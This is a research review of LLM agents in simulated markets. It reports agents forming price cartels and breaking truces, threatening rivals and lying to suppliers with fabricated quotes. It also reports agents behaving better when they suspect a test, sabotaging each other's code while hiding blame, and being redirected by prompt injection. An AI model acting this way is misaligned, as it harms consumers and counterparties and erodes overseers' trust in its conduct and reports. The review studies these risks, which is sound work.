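Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two firms, each run by a language model, that chose how much to produce of two goods over 50 rounds. The price of each good was 100 minus half its total output. In the main setup, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many rounds there would be. The current version of the paper tests six models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, always with two copies of the same model.

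At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm produces about 47 units of the good it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, and both goods sell for about 63. If each firm makes only its cheaper good and acts as a monopolist, it produces 60 units at a price of 70. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up the only seller of one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73% of its competitive level. Two full monopolies would have reduced it to 67%. Many of the six models divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

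This specialisation is partly efficient because the cheaper producer makes each good, but efficiency cannot be the main explanation, because GPT-4.1 agents also divided the markets when the two costs were 49 and 50. Lin and colleagues argue that the agents expected retaliation, since none re-entered a market after leaving it. Such a threat could work in theory. With costs of 40 and 50, each firm earns 1,800 a round if both specialise and act as monopolists, about 1,444 if they compete, and 2,000 in a round when it alone re-enters the other's market. Keppo and colleagues' condition implies that staying out is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.36.

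But no firm re-entered, so none experienced retaliation, and the firms may have stayed out simply because they lacked data. Each agent saw only the last 15 rounds, so after 15 rounds outside a market it had no figures to judge whether selling there would be profitable, except any in its own notes. Forcing a firm to re-enter, as Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut, would help to separate the two explanations.

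### Do different models break collusion?

In most of these experiments, all the sellers in a market were copies of one program. Real competitors may buy their pricing tools from different companies, and these tools may be designed for different goals or use different data. Three studies of such differences reached conclusions that seem to conflict at first.

Keppo and colleagues found that collusion was fragile. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition and up to 1,000 periods per run. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80. The average fell to 1.62 when one agent was prompted to care only about the current period, and to 1.58 when one could not see its rival's past prices. Both results are consistent with collusion requiring patience and a good chance of detecting price cuts.

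An LLM agent and a Q-learning program never settled on a stable price, and their lowest price at the end of a run averaged between 1.51 and 1.58. Replacing one agent's model with a 14-billion-parameter version barely changed the price, which averaged 1.78. This result is weak evidence about models from competing vendors, though, because the two models came from the same family.

Keppo and colleagues also did five runs per condition with GPT-5-mini and concluded that differences between sellers weakened collusion there too. Prices fell, but profits probably rose. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. When one agent cared only about the current period, the average was 2.00. If both sellers charged about the average, the profit index rose from roughly 0.14 to 0.96, because the first price was too high even for the sellers and the second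 was close to the one a cartel would choose.

The paper's results on the number of sellers also look different with other benchmarks. The paper compares every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table below shows the benchmarks recalculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
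|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

The last column shows how far the average price had moved from the competitive price towards the monopoly price. Three agents reached exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, although they might have chosen it because it is a round number. Five agents never settled, and the table gives their lowest price at the end. That price is about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, although Keppo and colleagues describe it as only 3% above the competitive level. Adding sellers weakened collusion in this experiment but did not eliminate it.

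In September 2026, Lee tested models from different companies directly, filling four-seller markets with the cheapest models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each model used as little reasoning as its provider allowed and received a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt. He ran each mix 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The results below cover the last 50 periods of each run, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of them.

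| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average index was lower in mixed markets (0.31) than in single-model markets (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the single-model average, but markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents were the most collusive of all. In the three markets that paired GPT with another model, the index ranged from −0.11 to 0.35, and at most three of 20 runs settled.

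Opening prices explain much of this pattern. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude agents at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then nearly stopped changing them, so markets that opened at higher prices tended to end at higher prices.

Fear of retaliation explains much less. After period 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in the period after a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, Gemini agents charged 1.85, while DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 and earned significantly more. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each would have earned more by charging less.

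Lee's results agree with some other work on models from different companies. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 paper, reused Lin and colleagues' two-good market and found that GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash colluded about as much with each other as with copies of themselves.

Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model can behave competitively or collusively depending on how a firm sets it up. In their main market, products were identical and the cheapest seller won every customer. In one set-up, an agent saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and chose a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices high, leaving consumers 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other set-up, an agent saw a summary of its own results and chose a set of probabilities from which to draw prices, doing so only once every 25 or 50 periods. With two of these agents,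 consumers got 95% of the gains.

Further tests, in a market with slightly different products, traced the gap to what the agents could see. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the difference between the average price and the competitive price. This supports Keppo and colleagues' finding about data access, although the size of the effect is uncertain because each condition was run only five times.

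Hiding rivals' prices did not guarantee competition, however. Bichler and colleagues paired a Gemini 3 Flash agent that saw the full price history with one that saw only summaries and set probabilities in every period. When both could see rival prices, the market price ended near its ceiling of 0.36. When the second agent could not see them, the market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, still more than twice the competitive level. The second agent could tell from its own sales that high prices were working, and it earned 71% of the industry's profit. Each result comes from a single run, so we don't know how often these outcomes would occur.

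The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues mostly changed what sellers wanted or could observe, which affects whether a threat can work. Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and changed only the model. Agents from different companies could still settle at a high price if they started high and stopped adjusting. Buying tools from different vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that firms will compete, especially if those tools all see one another's prices.

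### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The evidence discussed so far comes from simulations, but Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, using data from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to these stations around 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed locally, their margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

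This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, which should also help a station that adopts the software when its rival does not. It suggests that competition weakened when both stations used software. Stations might have adopted it because their local market was already changing, so the researchers used brand-wide adoption decisions to separate the software's effect from local conditions. They could not see the algorithms, so the study cannot show whether competition weakened through the threat of price wars or because the programs simply stopped undercutting each other.

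Keppo and colleagues cite the study as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms. But the study compares places where both stations used software with places where only one did, and it does not show that the two stations used the same kind. The software also predates LLM pricing agents, which Keppo and colleagues considered, in January 2026, too new for a comparable field study.

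## Do rival agents make agreements, and do they keep them?

Sellers that can exchange messages can agree on a high price instead of waiting for one to emerge. Explicit collusion is an agreement, communicated between sellers, to fix their prices or divide their market. Such agreements are illegal in most countries, so a human cartel cannot ask a court to enforce one. AI agents in a simulation can't have their agreements enforced either, so any of them can promise one price and charge another.

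### The arithmetic of a price floor

In July 2026, the AI testing company Andon Labs had three LLM agents run competing vending machines in a simulation. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Suppose three vending machines stand side by side. Each operator pays $1.50 for a can of cola, and all three agree to charge at least $2.15. Customers buy a total of 300 cans a day from the cheapest machine, or evenly from all three if the prices are equal.

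| | Profit per can | Cans sold | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each seller, if all charge $2.15** | $0.65 | 100 | $65 |
| **A seller that charges $2.14 alone** | $0.64 | 300 | $192 |
| **Each of its two rivals** | $0.65 | 0 | $0 |

Cutting the price by a cent costs the seller almost nothing per can and triples its sales. Its rivals now earn nothing, and their best response is to charge $2.13. If the sellers keep undercutting each other, the price falls close to $1.50.

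Only the prospect of that price war keeps sellers from undercutting the floor. A seller that undercuts earns an extra $127 on the first day. If its rivals notice overnight and the price falls to cost, it loses the $65 a day it would have made, so a two-day price war is enough to cancel the gain. But each further day that nobody notices earns it another $127. In the terms used earlier for tacit collusion, three sellers of identical goods need a discount factor of at least two thirds to sustain the floor.

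The agreement changes none of these figures, but it settles which of many possible prices the sellers will charge and lets them recognise $2.14 as a breach rather than an ordinary price. Messages also let sellers threaten a price war before anyone has cheated. As in the earlier pricing game, none of this should help if the agents know when the game ends. In the auction and vending experiments below, the agents knew the end date, yet many still made agreements.

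### Sellers that can send each other messages

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, gave sellers a message channel to see how they would use it. In each market, five LLM buyers and five LLM sellers traded an unnamed metal. Each lot was worth $100 to every buyer and cost every seller $80, and each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise profit and did not suggest collusion.

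The researchers ran three experiments. The first compared markets where sellers could message each other with markets where they could not. It used GPT-4.1 and ran ten sessions per condition. The second varied which AI model the sellers used. In the third, the sellers faced an overseer, pressure from their chief executive, or both.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
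| **Messages** | $90.52 | $451 |
| **No messages** | $87.71 | $613 |
| **Five GPT-4.1 sellers** | $91.44 | $603 |
| **Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | $89.37 | $638 |
| **Five Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers** | $88.63 | $536 |
| **Messages and oversight** | $86.24 | $365 |
| **Messages and urgency** | $96.26 | $378 |
| **Messages, oversight and urgency** | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers with a message channel asked for higher prices, and their asks grew more alike over the session. They also more often planned to coordinate, according to another model that rated their private reasoning. But there is no sign that this raised their profits. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, against 79 for sellers without messages. The profit estimates are imprecise enough that the true difference could be small.

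Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but any price between $80 and $100 clears the market, because all five buyers and all five sellers want to trade at any price in that range. The average price of $96 shows that sellers got most of the gains from trade, but they could have done this either by colluding or by each bargaining hard independently. The sellers' messages and written plans are therefore better evidence of collusion than their prices.

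Model choice had a modest effect. Claude sellers conceded to buyers more readily, and the mixed group earned the most in total, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The buyers may have mattered as much, since GPT-4.1 sellers earned $451 in the first experiment and $603 in the second, where some buyers ran on Claude.

The oversight condition added an agent that read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. Sellers read in their prompt that they would lose their trading licences if the overseer caught them colluding. The highest score triggered a five-character limit on every seller's messages. Some sellers then sent a single downward arrow or an emoji, which the others could read as advice on price. Even so, coordination fell and prices were the lowest of any condition.

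An urgent message from the chief executive reversed this. It told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would "decommission" any seller without healthy margins. Prices rose to about $96 whether or not the overseer was present. As Agrawal and colleagues note, however, a seller could comply without colluding by refusing low-priced trades. Sellers who received the urgent message alone completed only about 23 trades. The experiment shows that a threat from the principal outweighed one from the regulator, but not that sellers had to coordinate to respond to the principal's threat.

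Both models date from early 2025. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a similar test with newer agents. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game in which they all paid the same wholesale price and each sought its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

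Agents without a communication channel matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone don't establish collusion, because competing sellers of identical products also charge the same price. Competition would keep that price close to cost, but Anthropic doesn't report the prices or profits needed to check this. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion, though they don't show how long the agents kept to them. Anthropic also ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents could communicate but all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

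### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs has followed agreements over much longer periods. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an LLM agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. It is scored on its bank balance at the end of the year. In a separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may email and trade with each other, but each is still scored on its own balance. Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so the price-floor arithmetic applies almost unchanged.

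Reports of cartels began in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It recruited three rivals to charge the same prices of $2.50 and $3.00, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs also accused it of deceiving other players and said, as quoted by Inc., that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models".

Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often, and Andon Labs found no cases of the other deceptive behaviour (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). In one run, the agent considered whether the simulation prohibited price coordination, decided that it did not, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war, the punishment that the theory requires. It warned one seller, which had already lowered its prices, that it and another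 agent had far deeper reserves and that the seller "would bleed out first".

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported on five Arena runs between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel but finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, because a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

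The competitors in the next round, in July 2026, were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Comparing their reliability would require dividing these counts by the number of truces each agent joined, because an agent that makes more agreements has more chances to break one.

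The agents could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and no action followed. Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors anyway. It also broke truces, but did not win the round. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first, even though it paid customers $655 in refunds across the six games and Opus 5 paid $8.54.

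In the most recent Arena round, in September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three models in four games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. Its predecessor had colluded in every game two months earlier, so a tendency to form cartels is not a fixed feature of LLM agents, or even of one company's models. However, the opponents had also changed, which may partly explain the difference, because a cartel needs at least two willing members.

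### Scores alone and against rivals

Press reports often confuse the two versions of the benchmark. TechRepublic and Vending Times both gave $11,182 as Opus 5's result against other agents, but that is its average when it ran a machine alone. The July Arena balances in this table are approximate and come from TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising another outlet's report.

| Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena |
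|---|---|---|
| **July 2026** | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | – | $3,200 |
| **September 2026** | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Every model with both solo and Arena figures earned less in the Arena, and the ranking sometimes changed. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone, but slightly worse when they competed. Arena scores from different rounds are not comparable because each score depends on the opponents.

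### Lying to suppliers

The September models refused to fix prices but still deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it invented the number. This excludes memory errors, which are common.

In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged these lower prices. It also said it had done business with that distributor for months, when it had been three weeks. In another run, its supplier refused to lower the price of sodas from $1.35 to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Grok 4.7 cited a rival quote of $2.45 when the real price was $2.55.

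GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

A false quote counts as manipulation here because it works by changing what the supplier believes about the alternatives. Andon Labs' examples come from solo runs, so pressure from a rival seller cannot explain them. They also show that an agent's refusal to collude is weak evidence that it is honest elsewhere. Opus 5.5 turned down about thirty chances to fix prices but also calculated a fake price list for a supplier.

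### When agents know that it is a test

LLM agents often recognise that they are in a simulation, and some have used this as an excuse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and before one cartel formed, Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices. If these agents would behave better with real customers, the danger is smaller than the Arena results suggest.

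The same awareness can make an agent more careful. Opus 4.8 declined at least one cartel because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thought its refusals came from fear of consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had declined on ethical grounds. An agent that behaves well only because it expects to be punished during a test might behave worse in an unmonitored market.

Claude Fable 5.2 was extremely cautious. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relayed Andon Labs' account of the model's solo runs in November 2026. The model recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customer complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and ranked 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, since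 the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and planned bankruptcies.

The best direct measurement of how models behave when told they are being tested comes from programming tasks rather than markets. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to take an improper shortcut, and compared runs with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they suggest that recent models may differ sharply in how much a test changes their conduct.

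In Anthropic's own safety tests, a judge model found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic did not report whether awareness of being tested made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The effect is also unknown in the Arena, where Opus 5.5 may have refused to collude because of its training or because it suspected a test. Running the same games with and without a line like peralice's would help to tell which.

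Testing agents in real markets avoids part of the problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and compete for profit from real customers. In the early results, several businesses made four sales or fewer, and all of those lost money, so there is little profit so far for agents to protect by colluding.

### Three agents and one codebase

Agents also need agreements when their principals want incompatible things. In another experiment from the same August 2026 work, Anthropic told three copies of a model to each rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each agent worked on its own machine, had access to the shared program and did not know at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

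At most one agent could carry out its orders. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's work and protected their own, sometimes disguising who was responsible.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group contained the episodes that never settled.

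| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** | Mostly by force or not at all; dozens never settled |
| **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** | Mostly settled, usually within two hours |
| **Mythos 5** | 98% by truce |

The truces often began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. The agents then apologised in written notes, removed the harmful code and asked a person to intervene. Some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended in a truce after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. All three agents in an episode were copies of the same model, so a truce rate of 98% may not carry over to agents from different companies.

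In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by agreeing to measure how well the program ran in each language and keep the winner. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, proposed an "objective, verifiable criterion" while noting privately that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that seemed neutral enough for the others to accept, and reminded itself not to appear to be "metric shopping". The other agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

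The agents kept the agreement even though nothing outside them enforced it. Whether it was a good agreement depends on whose interests count. It ended a destructive conflict, and the contest measured something real. But two principals lost without being consulted, under criteria chosen by an agent with a stake in the result. A truce that refers the conflict to a person avoids this problem, because the people who gave the orders can decide which order should stand.

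### Does collusion outlast its incentive?

In October 2026, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether LLM agents stop colluding when collusion is no longer profitable. In each episode, two agents looked for bugs in a piece of code, exchanged short messages about what they had done, and then accepted or rejected each other's work.

Agents were allowed to accept only after seeing their partner's complete log. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and each message could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject every time. But agents received 10 points for a verdict that matched the true quality of the work, and accepting usually earned more than rejecting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

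He saved each pair's history at its second collusive episode, then restarted from that point several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive, for 15 histories per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None: the reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops without notice** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
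| **Reward stops with notice** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **10-point penalty, unexplained** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **10-point penalty with an audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Reward stops, both memories wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the agents needed the incentive to start colluding but not to continue. Collusion was just as persistent when it began with an explicit agreement as when one agent quietly relaxed the rule. This comparison covers only two of the models, because GPT-6-Luna never made an explicit agreement.

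Replacing one agent only partly stopped the collusion. After the reward had stopped, a newcomer with no memory never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. In GPT-6-Luna pairs, it re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. When the newcomer was from a different model, collusion re-formed in 69 of 90 runs.

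The most effective fix was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work. The colluding agents began reading the logs and accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. If they had merely been repeating an old habit, they would have kept accepting it.

Neither agent in these pairs could gain by betraying the other, because each agent's reward depended only on its own verdict. In a price cartel, a seller who has agreed to a floor of $2.15 can gain by undercutting it. Cahyono's explanation is that the agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, a belief that can persist without a reward or a particular partner. He selected only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might have stopped more easily.

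Cahyono tried to repeat the test with GPT-6-Luna in two markets, a Bertrand game using Fish and colleagues' prompts and a double auction in which sellers could chat. The test did not work in either, because new agents charged high prices before they had any history together, so high prices after a memory wipe could not show whether a cartel had survived.

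## How do agents mislead each other when they bargain, sell and buy?

People can lose money through their agents without anyone lying. If the other side's agent bargains better, its principal gets the better price, and the loser may never notice. Deception makes this worse, especially when buyers know little beyond what sellers tell them.

### When one agent bargains better

Anthropic measured the effect of unequal skill in Project Deal, an office marketplace it ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Sixty-nine employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The goods changed hands in only one of the all-Opus markets,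 where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, a broken bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

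Participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near 4, but participants' rankings showed no clear difference either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

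In Anthropic's experiment, some participants asked their agents to be friendly, while others told them to bargain hard and start with low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price that buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, which explained nearly all of the difference. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. Anthropic notes a tension with earlier research, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

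The participants were volunteers from one company who traded with colleagues, using money from their employer. Both models were made by Anthropic, which has since replaced them. The agents chose whom to deal with, so part of Opus's advantage may come from finding more eager buyers rather than from haggling.

A few agents said untrue things. One apologised for a late reply, claiming it had been busy moving into a new place. The story had no obvious benefit for the agent's principal, and Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online.

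Other agents lie for gain, for example by giving suppliers false quotes in Vending-Bench. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception among agents that bargained with partial information. But lying more does not always help them win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents had a deception rate above 84% even when their instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 on the paper's scale but did not improve win rates. In multi-turn exchanges, one group of strong models won 80% of the time without permission and 66% with it.

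### Many sellers and one first offer

A buyer in a larger market also has to decide which sellers to contact and when to stop looking. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated this at Microsoft with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer's agent searches a directory, sends messages to some of the businesses, receives itemised offers and pays for one. Some customers want Mexican food and others want building work. Each also wants one or two extras, such as parking or live music, and an order that lacks anything on the list is worth nothing:

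utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, one that meets every requirement is worth $40. A customer who pays $18 for it gains $22, but loses the $18 if the restaurant doesn't have the required parking.

The researchers then let some businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions. The researchers tested invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and fake credentials such as a Michelin listing. They also tested two kinds of prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it. The stronger kind combined an emergency announcement with a claim that the FBI was investigating the competitors.

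Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all attempts to manipulate it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were far more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on the two small models.

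Even the resistant models rarely compared offers. Across the models, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, an article that accompanied the paper, reports that Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer 93.3% of the time and GPT-4o always did. All the percentages in the article's breakdown by model are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may be based on only 15 purchases. An agent loses nothing by taking the first offer if the later ones are no better. But if agents behave this way in general, a business gains more by replying quickly than by lowering its price.

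When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total utility of restaurant customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see, and Sonnet 4 often contacted ones that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that unsuitable businesses fill the agent's prompt with irrelevant messages and send some of the early offers, which the agent tends to accept.

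### Sellers that inflate their listings

All the models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with newer ones. The closest test of 2026 models is *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), in which sellers wrote their own descriptions of their goods. The goods were real programs, ten that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram. Before the market opened, the researchers ran every program on 360 questions, such as a product's price or an account's number of followers, so they knew which questions each program could answer.

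Each program had a seller agent that could see an example of the program's real output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each program. Its only instruction was to get its program chosen more often. In every round, the sellers could rewrite their descriptions, and buyer agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol picked a program for each question. The buyers saw only the descriptions.

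The researchers tested five seller models, and with every model, sellers promised more and more data in their descriptions, including data that the program usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers still got their answers. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much more. By the end, their Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims contradicted by the seller's own example, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models.

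The Gemini sellers also copied wording from the descriptions of the most popular programs until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Buyers then chose largely by position in the list, although the order was random. On Amazon, the share of buyers' questions that were answered fell from 89% to about 30%, compared with 28% for random picks. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%, compared with 35% for random picks.

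The experiment's design removed the usual penalty for false advertising. A buyer that paid for Amazon data and received none would normally avoid that seller, but these buyers started each question with no memory and saw no vendor names or reviews. The experiment therefore shows what happens when buyers depend entirely on sellers' own claims. All the sellers in a market ran on the same model, which probably made copying more uniform. The large gap between Gemini and the other models, under identical instructions, suggests a firm can test for the problem before it deploys a seller.

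Reviews and vendor names help less if one seller can appear under many names. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a second-hand market that a single principal flooded with deceptive listings from many seller identities. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for quality, and honest sellers lose business, a problem economists call a market for lemons. Most of the models tested failed to keep the market working, but further training on market simulations produced agents that could keep it working.

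### When the platform and the sellers exploit the same bias

A platform controls the order in which a shopping agent sees products, and sellers control the wording. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what happens when both learn from what makes them money. Six sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices, and a shopping agent gives each product a score:

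score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

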